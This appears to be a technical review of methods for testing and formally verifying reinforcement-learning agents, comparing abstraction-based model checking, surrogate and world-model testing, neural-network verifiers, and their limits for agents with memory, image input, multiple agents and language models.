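In the drone task, an agent steers between buildings in random wind and must have at least a 95% probability of avoiding collisions and staying in the area. Pranger and colleagues tested five agents, each designed for a different wind strength, and determined whether each agent met this requirement from each of the 25,517 states. The agents for the three weakest winds met it from every state where that was possible. The agent for the second-strongest wind failed from 15 states where a better agent would have met the requirement, and the agent for the strongest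 wind failed from 775 such states.

Before the first query, the lower bound equals the risk of the best possible agent, so if it already exceeds the limit in a state, no agent could meet the limit there. Random testing with 50,000 queries found 613 failed tests at the second-strongest setting and 1,120 at the strongest, but a failed test alone doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided the failure.

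Ranking also saved time. For the weakest wind, the whole analysis took 4.5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes with queries in random order. For the strongest wind, it took 40 minutes instead of 67.

In these experiments, testing could stop once the bounds were within 5 percentage points of each other. For a requirement of at most 1%, an assessor would need a smaller tolerance, because bounds of 0.5% and 4% would leave a state undecided. The method also works only for agents that always take the same action in a given state, and Pranger and colleagues leave random policies to future work.

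### What grouping does to the guarantee

For the video game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues add an optional grouping step to the basic method. They select the states with a rank above 0.8 and use k-means to group those with similar positions, speeds, ski angles and ranks. They then run the agent from a random 20% of the states in each group. They count the whole group as unsafe if any of these runs ends in a collision, and as safe otherwise.

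With an average of 25 states per group, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the running time from 127 to 86 minutes. Larger groups needed more tests because one failure marks more states as unsafe, and the method must test more states around them.

The guarantee no longer holds once states are grouped, because only some states in each group are tested. In a group of 25 with five tests, a single unsafe state goes unnoticed 80% of the time, and three unsafe states all go unnoticed about half the time. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss unsafe behavior. In a random environment, an unsafe state can also pass its test by luck, because each test is a single run.

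These errors also affect the bounds for other states. When the method calculates bounds for the states that lead to a group that passed testing, it treats that group as a safe end point, so one missed failure can make the upper bounds too low. A group that failed may contain safe states, which can make the lower bounds too high. So after grouping, neither bound is proven.

Grouping states preserves the guarantee if the agent must take the same action in every state of a group. Trainify's agents do, so one query per group is enough. For other agents, Gross and colleagues have a sound alternative that permits every action the agent takes anywhere in the group. If a taxi drives on with a fuel level of 9 or 10 but refuels at 8, the model allows both actions at all three levels. The agent's true risk lies between the model's best and worst cases. This method saves no queries, because the assessor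 has to query every state in the group.

### When the environment model is wrong or too large

An error in the environment model affects both the bounds and the choice of queries. Suppose a wrong move at the third junction causes a crash with probability 20%, but the model has 1%. After one right move at the first junction, the correct upper bound is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.8$, or 24%, but the assessor believes it is 5.95%. The error also puts the third junction last in the query order, so an assessor with a 6% limit would stop before querying it.

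The agent's answers remain valid, however, because they don't depend on the model's probabilities. An assessor who discovers the error can correct the model, recompute the bounds with the old answers and query only the states that now matter. If the assessor knows only a range for a probability, they can use an interval MDP, which includes the whole range. Volk and colleagues describe Storm's support for such models. With a range of 0 to 5% for the third junction, the upper bound after the first query would be 9.75%.

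In practice, the probabilities are often uncertain. Gross constructed many of the bridge model's probabilities artificially and warns against relying on the absolute figures. The model also assumes that the agent always sees a bridge's true condition, although trained inspectors can rate the same component several points apart. The probabilities in the sepsis model of *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) are estimated from about 17,000 patient records. The paper contrasts exact model checking with statistical estimates of a treatment policy's value, which vary with the sample, but its exact results still depend on those estimated probabilities.

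Model size limits importance-driven testing more than COOL-MC, because the ranking starts with the full model and recomputes the bounds for all its states in every round. In the 10 by 10 collision task, Storm ran out of memory on Gross and colleagues' laptop with the full model, but not with the induced chain. On that machine, an assessor could have checked the chain with a million queries to the agent, but could not have computed the ranking meant to reduce that number. Even in Skiing, with grouping, computing the bounds took 40 minutes, while querying the agent took 8.5 minutes. A Cart-Pole grid with 100 intervals per variable would have about 45 times as many states as Skiing.

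If there is no usable model, an assessor may be able to compare the agent with a safer one. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the risk of a new policy using the largest ratio between its action probabilities and those of a "safe" base policy, whose risk is estimated from data. To illustrate such a bound, suppose no action is ever more than 1.01 times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy. Then no 100-step episode can be more than $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely, so a base risk of 0.1% becomes at most 0.27%. With a ratio of 1.1, the factor is nearly 14,000, so the bound is useless.

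## What do black-box testing and white-box verification do better?

Importance-driven testing needs a complete model of the environment, which most assessors don't have. Black-box testing and white-box verification need neither that model nor abstract states. A black-box tester can search for start conditions that make the agent fail in the simulator, without inspecting the agent's internals. A white-box verifier can use the network's weights to prove properties of its decisions.

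### Predicting failures from the training log

Every training episode begins with a configuration. In a parking task, this is the target space, the spaces already taken, and the car's position and heading. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, presented INDAGO, which learns from the log which configurations lead to failure. The learned model is a surrogate, because it predicts the result of a test without running it. INDAGO works as follows:

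1. Train a small neural network on pairs of configuration and outcome (pass or fail). For a new configuration, it outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
2. Start from a configuration, for example one that failed during training.
3. Calculate which entry of the configuration affects the score most, and change that entry to raise the score. This uses the gradient of the surrogate, so it doesn't require the agent's weights.
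4. Reject invalid configurations, such as one with a car already in the target space.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then run the agent on the configurations with the highest scores.

INDAGO does not use the agent's internals, but it requires the training log, so it is a grey-box method by the definitions used here. Biagiola and Tonella tested it on the parking task, a walking humanoid robot and a car that drives by camera. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method by Uesato and colleagues, which also predicts failures but only picks the highest-scoring candidates from a large random set.

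A search for the highest score can return many versions of the same accident. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) therefore adds a second goal in INDAGO-Nexus, which is to maximize the distance from configurations already selected. The search keeps every configuration that no other beats on both goals, then selects one that balances the two.

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures per run, fewer than INDAGO's 14.5. But when Bartlett and colleagues grouped the failures by the path the car took, INDAGO-Nexus had found 7 groups and INDAGO 5. In the driving task, the median was 5.5 groups for INDAGO-Nexus and 3 for INDAGO. In the humanoid task, both tools found one group.

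Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner. This result is doubtful because INDAGO's recorded time in the parking task was 150.53, with an interquartile range of only 0.03 over 50 runs. The time a randomised search takes to find its first failure should vary much more, so 150.53 looks like a fixed running time.

### Labels from an agent that no longer exists

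To see how many of the logged outcomes still hold, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, reran most of the logged configurations for the same three tasks with the final agent:

| Task | Configurations rerun | Recorded failure, now a pass | Recorded pass, now a failure | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
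| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

A failure rate of 2.6% means that about 118 of the parking configurations failed in the log, and roughly three in five of those passed when rerun. About three in five of the humanoid's recorded failures also became passes, but its failure rate hardly changed because about as many recorded passes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since outcomes can vary between runs and each configuration was rerun only once.

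A surrogate trained on the old labels therefore learns some weaknesses that the agent no longer has and misses some that it has gained. Evaluations that use the old labels as the truth have the same problem, and the logged episodes in STARLA's training data could have it too.

### Imagining the episode

INDAGO discards everything in the log between the start of an episode and its outcome. Xu and colleagues' tool, DreamTest, uses every step. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how an episode continues, on the logged observations, actions and rewards. To score a new configuration, DreamTest proceeds as follows:

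1. Convert the configuration into the world model's internal state.
2. Predict the action that the agent would take.
3. Predict the next internal state, with some randomness, because the same start can lead to different episodes.
4. Predict the probability $d_t$ that the episode ends at this step, and a failure score $y_t$ for the case that it does.
5. Return to step 2 until the imagined episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

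The score for one imagined episode weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

$$s = \sum_t \Big[\prod_{u<t}(1-d_u)\Big]\, d_t\, y_t$$

Suppose an episode has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, with a failure score of 0.9, and otherwise ends at the second step, with a score of 0.1. Then $s = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. DreamTest averages $s$ over several imagined episodes. It does not query the agent or the simulator until it has selected its tests.

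The table compares DreamTest with the best of five surrogates that use only configurations and outcomes. The ranking score uses the labels from the reruns and is the precision (the share of flagged configurations that fail) averaged over all possible thresholds. The last two columns give the average number of new failures among 50 tests, with ten models of each kind combined and the best search method for each kind.

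| Task | Ranking score, random order | Ranking score, best rival | Ranking score, DreamTest | New failures, best rival | New failures, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's ranking score is 97%, 12% and 39% higher than the best rival's, and its number of new failures is 29%, 22% and 79% higher. Neither gain is statistically significant for the humanoid. With one model instead of ten, DreamTest found 12.7 new failures for the humanoid, and the best rival found 11.7. INDAGO-Nexus, which Xu and colleagues could run only on the parking task, found 5.7 new failures there. It uses a single surrogate, so it is fair to compare it with a single DreamTest model, which found 10.2, and with INDAGO's own classifier, which found up to 5.4.

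Imagining the episode matters most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from the configuration, the ranking score on the old labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for driving, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

These counts treat a configuration as new if, after rounding to four decimal places, it differs from every recorded failure in at least one entry, so even a slight change to an old failure qualifies. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by behaviour, and DreamTest covered the most groups in most settings. The exception was driving with a genetic search, where about 37 of the 50 tests failed but 33 of those were exact copies of recorded failures. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier evaluations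 counted such copies as discoveries, so INDAGO's 50% lead may include some copies.

As with CASTLE's model, a wrong prediction wastes a run but cannot create a failure. Training oversamples failures, so the score is not a failure probability, and an assessor cannot average the scores to estimate how often the agent fails.

Whether the method saves time depends on the simulator's speed. In the parking task, random testing found 0.5 new failures in 50 runs, so finding 14.5 would take about 1,450 runs, or four hours at ten seconds per run. Training ten world models one after another takes over three hours, and the search takes another 30 to 60 minutes. The method is worth using when runs take longer than ten seconds, or when they use a physical robot that someone has to watch.

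### Testing without a log

An assessor without the log can still use knowledge of the task. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced Prior Random Testing, which spreads tests evenly over the possible start states but tries the hardest region first. The method is strictly black-box because it needs only a pass or fail from each run. It doesn't use these results to choose the next test, so a tester can write the whole list in advance.

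For a single variable, the method puts each new test as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose the variable runs from 0 to 1, with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest test, but the end point 1 is 0.3 away. The next test is therefore at 1, and the one after that is at 0.5. The actual values vary slightly at random. With several variables, the method first sets the one with the widest gap, then repeats the procedure for the next variable, using only existing tests with a similar value of the variable already set.

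This rule favours the ends of each range. In Cart-Pole, the ends are the hardest starts, because the cart is far from the centre and already moving. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at rest at the bottom of the valley, so the tester rearranges the scale to make the method try the middle first.

Lin and colleagues selected agents that rarely fail and counted the tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

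| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best of four other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

Compared with random testing, the reduction in tests is between 58% and 87%. The humanoid figure is partly luck. Random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure in an agent that fails 112 times in 100,000, not 1,261. Measured against 893, the reduction is only 41%. For the other three tasks, the same correction leaves a reduction of at least 75%. The lead over two of the other tools on the humanoid was also not statistically significant.

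In Cart-Pole, the other tools all did worse than random testing. Three of them use the reward to guide the search, and every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't indicate which successes were close to failure. In Mountain Car, by contrast, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz used them to find a failure in 96 tests (not counting 2,000 episodes of preparation). Lin and colleagues had also guessed the hard region slightly wrong, expecting failures around position −0.5 when most were near −0.3.

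Whether these failures matter in practice depends on where the agent starts. The standard Cart-Pole simulator starts the cart within 0.05 units of the centre, but Lin and colleagues allowed starts up to 0.9 units away. They confirmed that other agents can succeed from the failing starts in Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, so the failures are real mistakes. But a deployed agent that always starts near the centre might never make them.

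Searching the simulator can find hard situations when nobody knows which ones are hard. Biagiola and Tonella describe a 2022 method by Tappler and colleagues that looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task, and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The test situations are the states just before these dead ends, where another action would still have been safe. The method brings the agent to one of these states and then lets it act.

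### Proving a claim about one decision

A white-box verifier also covers the inputs that no tester has tried, because it calculates with a whole region at once.

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons and the output

$$y = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x).$$

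Suppose an output above 1.5 is unsafe. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so simple bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for $y$ and cannot exclude an unsafe output. But $y$ never exceeds 1 because the two neurons are never both positive, which their separate ranges do not show.

One remedy is to split the input range. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so $y$ is at most 1, and the same bound holds on the other half by symmetry. The other remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. For $x$ between -1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $\max(0,-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels out, which shows that $y$ is at most 1 without a split. Tools such as α,β-CROWN combine line bounds with splitting.

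Exact solvers such as Marabou, like the solver in Bacci and Parker's tool, instead go through the two cases for each neuron (its output is either 0 or its input). One combination of cases is easy to check, but a network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ combinations. Bounds rule out many of them in practice, though not always enough.

This difficulty does not come from a badly designed solver. A network can encode a logic puzzle in which every condition has the form "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

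$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B - C)$$

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The output neuron adds up these values, and further neurons can rule out inputs that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1. Whoever can determine whether the output ever reaches the number of conditions can therefore solve the puzzle. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as such puzzles, and every known algorithm for them can take exponential time in the worst case.

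In Marzari and colleagues' 2026 comparison, many verifiers performed similarly on the aircraft system ACAS Xu. On networks for tasks such as Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, bound propagation was faster than exact solving, and its lead grew with the number of checks. The verifiers in these comparisons checked whether sensor noise could change the agent's action for the worse.

Most of these tools check one decision at a time, because that requires only the network and a region of inputs. Checking a ten-step episode requires ten linked copies of the network, with 1,280 neurons instead of 128, and rules for how one state leads to the next. Verifier developers also share a file format for questions about single decisions, so they can compare tools on the same problems.

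The tool whiRL checks a policy over several steps. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied version 2.0 to Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. The tool links $k$ copies of the policy and looks for a violation that takes $k$ steps. If there is none, it tries to prove that $k$ good states in a row, starting from any state, always lead to another good state. If the proof succeeds and the first $k$ steps from every initial state are also good, no later step can break the property. If the tool finds neither a violation nor a proof, it increases $k$ by one.

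One requirement was that Aurora slow down at the next step when network conditions are poor. The tool found a violation with $k = 1$, then used a binary search to find how bad conditions must be before Aurora reliably slows down. That threshold is more useful to a developer than a bare "fail". One or two steps were enough for each of the four properties that Amir and colleagues list, so a property of a long run sometimes has a short proof or counterexample. However, these results are little evidence about properties that need many steps.

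### Listing the unsafe inputs

When a verifier finds one unsafe input, the developer still doesn't know whether that input is an isolated point or part of a large unsafe region. Enumeration tools try to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. This problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, replace the proof with sampling. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on random inputs and trains decision trees to separate the unsafe inputs from the safe ones. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe takes the boxes in which every sampled input was unsafe. It then draws

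$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

new inputs from each box and keeps the box only if all of them are unsafe. For a box in which less than a fraction $R$ of the volume is unsafe, the chance of passing is at most $\delta$. With $R = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is 299, the same number as the failure-free episodes that limit a failure rate to 1%. If there are 1,000 boxes to test, some will pass by luck, but reducing $\delta$ a thousandfold raises $n$ only to 986.

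If a box already contains $n$ training samples, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. But the tree drew the box around those samples because they were unsafe, so they are not an independent test of the box.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four methods. VCAS is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds, and error is the share of the region it reports as unsafe that is actually safe.

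| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact enumeration | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP (bound propagation) | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe (sampling) | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-Pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0 | 32 s |
| Cart-Pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
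| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than exact enumeration, but it left out nearly a tenth of the unsafe region. PREMAP is a fairer comparison because its coverage is about the same as RF-ProVe's. RF-ProVe was 43 times faster than PREMAP on VCAS but only 1.4 times faster on Lunar Lander, and it gave up certainty for that speed.

Finding 90% of the dangerous situations is enough for a developer who wants more training data from them, but not for someone who has to certify that the agent is safe outside the listed boxes, because the remaining unsafe inputs are all outside them. For certification, it would be better to list the safe inputs. Incomplete coverage would then only make the result cautious, and the danger would come from unsafe inputs listed as safe by mistake.

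RF-ProVe is listed with the verifiers, but it needs only the network's output for each input it submits. If the unsafe output is simply an action, a customer could run RF-ProVe without the weights, so it is a black-box method.

### Comparing the results

The table sets out what an assessor has to obtain from the developer for each method, and what a result then means.

| Method | Access to the agent | Main cost | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
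|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | black-box: pass or fail per run | tens to hundreds of simulator runs | the agent fails in the simulator | no proof |
| INDAGO | grey-box: configurations and outcomes from the log | training one small network, then about 50 runs | the agent fails in the simulator | no proof |
| DreamTest | grey-box: every step in the log | hours of training, then about 50 runs | the agent fails in the simulator | no proof |
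| RF-ProVe | black-box: the action for any submitted state | seconds to about a minute in the survey | nearly all of a region leads to an unsafe action | no proof |
| Step-wise verifier | white-box: all weights | exponential in the worst case | an unsafe action for an input that may never occur | proof for every input in the region, for one decision |
| whiRL | white-box: all weights, plus rules for the next state | grows with the number of steps | a violation that the rules allow | proof for longer runs if the induction succeeds |

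If an agent passes a long series of random tests, that puts an upper bound on its failure rate, but passes in Prior Random Testing don't, because those tests aren't drawn at random from the states where the agent normally starts.

Some comparisons within each study are like for like. Lin and colleagues ran Prior Random Testing and random testing on the same agents and start ranges, and both methods need only the outcome. DreamTest and its rival surrogates learned from the same logged episodes and had the same 50 runs, although DreamTest used more of each episode. DreamTest's comparison with random testing is less equal, because it doesn't count the logged episodes (12,000 for the humanoid). A developer may already have these, but an assessor without the log would have to collect them first. A tool like MDPFuzz, which learns from its own runs, also has little chance to improve in only 50 runs.

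Results from different studies should not be ranked together. DreamTest found 21.5 humanoid failures in 50 tests, while Prior Random Testing needed 525 tests to find one, but these numbers don't show which method is better because the agents and tasks differed. In the DreamTest study, the log's starting postures varied three times as widely as in Lin and colleagues' study, and the agent failed in about 7% of them, compared with about 0.1% for Lin and colleagues' agent. The tasks also differed in length, at 300 and 1,000 steps.

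Comparing tests with proofs is even harder because their results measure different things. A verifier may find an unsafe action in a state the agent never reaches, and a tester may find a crash in which every action looked reasonable on its own.

The access levels also differ less in secrecy than their names suggest. DreamTest does not need the agent's network, but part of its world model is a copy of the agent's behaviour. The copy explained 82% of the variation in the agent's actions for parking, 79% for the humanoid and 64% for driving. A company that shares a complete log instead of its weights therefore still gives away a rough imitation of the policy. It could instead run a white-box verifier itself and publish only the verdict, but outsiders would then need a way to check that the product uses the verified weights.

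## Which agents are still too large or complex for abstraction?

Most of the agents described so far take a few numbers as input, choose an action from the current state alone, and work by themselves in an environment with fixed rules. Many agents in practical use differ in at least one of these ways, and each difference makes it harder to find a small number of reliable groups of states. In their 2026 survey of robot policies, Manganaris and colleagues call discrete abstractions the most formal but least scalable family of verification methods.

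### Agents with memory

Suppose a delivery robot passes a sign that says "left aisle closed" and reaches the junction ten steps later, when the sign is out of view. It can only choose correctly if it has stored the information. A recurrent policy stores it in a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the previous list and the current observation $o_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

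The action depends on $h_t$, so the robot can reach the same junction twice with the same sensor readings and turn a different way each time. An abstraction that groups only the environment's states merges these two visits.

If an assessor treats the hidden numbers as extra state variables and groups their values too, 64 hidden units with only two intervals each produce $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, groups. At one million groups per second, a program would need almost 600,000 years to list them.

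Many of these groups can never occur. Suppose one hidden unit is close to 1 after a "left aisle closed" sign and another after a "right aisle closed" sign, and no episode includes both signs. The grid still has groups in which both units are close to 1. The network was never trained on that combination, so it may steer the robot into a wall, and a verifier would then report a failure that no episode can produce.

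Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to filter out the impossible hidden states. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how often a policy makes a wrong decision in a given situation:

1. While the agent trains, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
2. Train a classifier on these pairs to predict whether a hidden state can occur in a given environment state.
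3. For the situation to be checked, draw many hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy once from each of them and report the share of unwanted actions.

In the navigation task, an unwanted action is one that leads to a collision. In the box task, two agents have to push a box together, and an unwanted action is one where an agent standing in front of the box doesn't push. The table shows results with a million random hidden states, at 99% confidence. The slower method in the last column computes bounds for whole regions of hidden states and uses the same kind of classifier.

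| Task | Hidden units | Unwanted actions, no filter | Unwanted actions, RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (percentage points) | Slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 by 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.0 | 1.4%, 216 seconds |
| Navigation, 8 by 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | 1.05 | 13.0%, 1,051 seconds |
| Navigation, 16 by 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 2.6 | no result in 45 minutes |
| Box, 10 by 10 | 16 | – | 1.2% | 1.8 | – |
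| Box, 20 by 20 | 32 | – | 1.7% | 2.1 | – |

On the smallest grid, including impossible hidden states inflated the estimated failure rate about 17-fold. RNN-ProVe's result there agrees with the slower method's and with the 1.44% from a check that used an exact list of the possible hidden states. Each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, which cannot include training the classifier.

The stated margins may be too narrow. In the 16 by 16 task, the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted 12.7% of the random hidden states. If its error rate on the random hidden states was also 1.64%, and most of those errors were false acceptances, about 13% of the accepted states would be impossible. The margin of 2.6 points accounts only for the 1.64%. The guarantee also requires independent draws, so ten times as many random hidden states should produce about ten times as many accepted ones. In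 the box tasks, they produced only about twice as many.

The percentages also give every accepted hidden state the same weight, however rarely it occurs, so a rate of 13.4% doesn't mean the agent crashes in 13.4% of its episodes.

The method cannot yet show that failures are very rare. To show that a failure rate is at most one in 10,000, the whole margin would have to be smaller than 0.01 percentage points, and the best classifier's error alone was about that large in these experiments. The method also covers only discrete states and observations, and the largest network had 32 hidden units, compared with 64 in the example above. Even so, Marzari and Marchesini have a result for 12 units where the slower method had none, and earlier methods that turn a recurrent policy into a finite automaton grow exponentially with the number of units.

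### Agents that see images

A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixel values. Even two brightness levels per pixel would give about $10^{2124}$ groups, too many for a grid to be practical. Clustering by distance gives fewer groups, but the distance between two images is a poor indicator of danger.

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. A cloud that darkens all 7056 pixels by 0.02 moves the image a distance of $0.02 \times \sqrt{7056} = 1.68$. A child who appears far ahead on the road and changes 20 pixels by 0.3 each moves it $0.3 \times \sqrt{20} = 1.34$. By this measure, the original image of the empty road is closer to the image with the child than to the image with the cloud.

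Decision trees have a similar problem with images, because each branch would test the brightness of a single pixel. The CAPS graph relies on such a tree and does not support image input.

Learned latent states are more promising, because training can group images by what happens next instead of by how they look. A child on the road changes what happens next, so an accurate model has to separate images with a child from otherwise similar images without one. But if children are rare in the training data, failing to separate these images barely increases the model's average error.

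Safety labels are another difficulty for agents that work from images. For Cart-Pole, the auto-encoded MDPs could take the label "too far out" directly from the cart's position, but an image doesn't give that position as a number. A simulator can supply the label during training, but a deployed agent would have to recognise the danger from the pixels, and can get it wrong. A single image also doesn't show speed, so many image-based agents need memory.

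Learned states have been used to train and test agents that act on images, but not to prove them safe. *Deep SPI* used them to train agents on Atari games, though Delgrange, a co-author, notes that the method doesn't yet use its learned model to choose actions. DreamTest used a learned model to find failures of a car that drives by camera. Neither study establishes an upper limit on how often an image-based agent fails.

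### Several agents at once

If an abstraction needs 1,000 groups for one agent, five agents need $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ joint groups, because any group of one agent can occur with any group of another. Listing them at a million per second would take over 30 years. Checking the agents separately requires only 5,000 groups.

Checking each agent separately is enough if the team's requirement consists only of requirements for individual agents, and each agent meets its own whatever the others do. In the box task, both agents must push when they are in front of the box, so Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and report the result for the worse one.

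That shows whether any agent can fail, but it understates how often the team fails. If each of five agents fails 2% of the time, the probability that at least one fails can be from 2% to 10%, and is 9.6% if the failures are independent. In the two box tasks, the team's failure rate could be up to twice the figure in the table.

Other requirements can't be split into separate checks for each agent. Suppose two robots each follow the rule "enter the crossing only if it is empty". If they arrive at the same moment, both see an empty crossing, enter and collide. Checking either robot alone would reveal no fault, because the requirement "no collision" concerns both.

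One solution is a contract that requires robot A to always wait for robot B. The assessor checks this for A alone, then checks B on the assumption that A waits. Together, the two results rule out the collision without a joint model. Manganaris and colleagues list several recent studies that use such contracts, but conclude that nobody has yet applied them to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need.

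Someone also has to find the right contract, which is hard if the agents learned to coordinate through their hidden states and no written rule describes what they do. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues leave open the question of when separate checks guarantee that a team is safe. Opponents make checking harder still, because the check must then allow for deliberate attempts to cause a failure.

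### Environments that change

An abstraction fitted to old data can merge states that have since become different. Suppose a warehouse has two aisles, and a robot collides on 0.1% of its trips through either one, so merging them is harmless. Then the warehouse sends its forklifts through the second aisle, and the risk there rises to 5%.

If the log contains 1,000 old trips and 100 new ones for each aisle, the expected number of collisions is about 7 in 2,200 trips, so the merged model's risk estimate is 0.3%. Discarding the old trips raises the estimate to 2.55%, which is half the true risk in the second aisle and far too high for the first. More data can't correct this error as long as the aisles share a group.

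The assessor has to test the grouping again, not just update the probabilities. That would be easy here. With a 5% risk of collision per trip, the chance of 100 trips through the second aisle without a collision is only 0.6%, so comparing the two aisles would probably reveal the change. But the comparison requires a log that records the aisle, because nobody can split the group afterwards if the program stored only group numbers.

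Delgrange proposes verification during learning to deal with such changes. The proposal centres on a foundation world model, a lasting model of many environments that a model checker can analyse. The agent could reuse parts of this model for new tasks instead of learning a new one each time.

The proposal builds partly on safe policy improvement, in which a program keeps every environment model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them. For example, if the data can't yet rule out forklifts in an aisle, one of these models includes them, and the program rejects a new policy that would do worse than the old one in that model. The practical versions still need a lot of data and work mainly for small environments with a fixed dataset.

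For situations that the model has never covered, Delgrange suggests a loop with a language model:

1. The language model proposes a formal requirement, based on instructions from people or on the agent's first observations.
2. It writes a small program that describes how the new part of the environment works, in a language that a model checker such as Storm can read.
3. The model checker tests the program against the requirement and returns any counterexample.
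4. The language model revises the program or the requirement.
5. The agent acts on the result, collects new observations and starts again.

In Delgrange's example, a blocked corridor prevents the delivery robot from meeting part of its original requirement, and the loop produces a new requirement and a new model that avoid the corridor.

Step 2 is the weak point. If the language model leaves out the forklifts, the check passes, and only the observations in step 5 can expose the omission, possibly through a collision. Delgrange does not test the loop in his paper, but he acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that errors can build up over repeated rounds.

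### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model usually receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier actions and their results. Every step adds text, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. If each of 20 steps can have ten results, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories. The network is also hard to analyse. Marzari and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume a network is piecewise linear, but the attention mechanism in these models is not.

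Gross and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2025 study of language models as policies, because the models were given only the current state and the tool used only their answers. They tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three simple tasks. The induced chains had between 4 and 691 states, and the tool did not group any states.

On Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 by 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of the models fell into the water with a probability of at least 96%, compared with 18% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, because it never got near the goal. It could reach only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares.

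Even at this size, one model that writes out its reasoning before answering took more than four hours for 17 states and did not finish the stock-market task within five hours. The results are exact, but they show little about agents trained on their tasks by reinforcement learning, because these models had no such training.

Other researchers accept the long histories and group the steps in recorded runs. *ProbGuard (2025)* groups them by which true-or-false statements about safety hold, like the predicates for neural policies, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions. Someone has to choose suitable statements for each field.

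*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the groups instead. The model reads all the recorded runs, proposes categories for actions and results, merges categories with the same meaning, and labels every step. An automata-learning algorithm then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. Like CASTLE's algorithm, it keeps two steps with the same label separate if what follows them differs enough.

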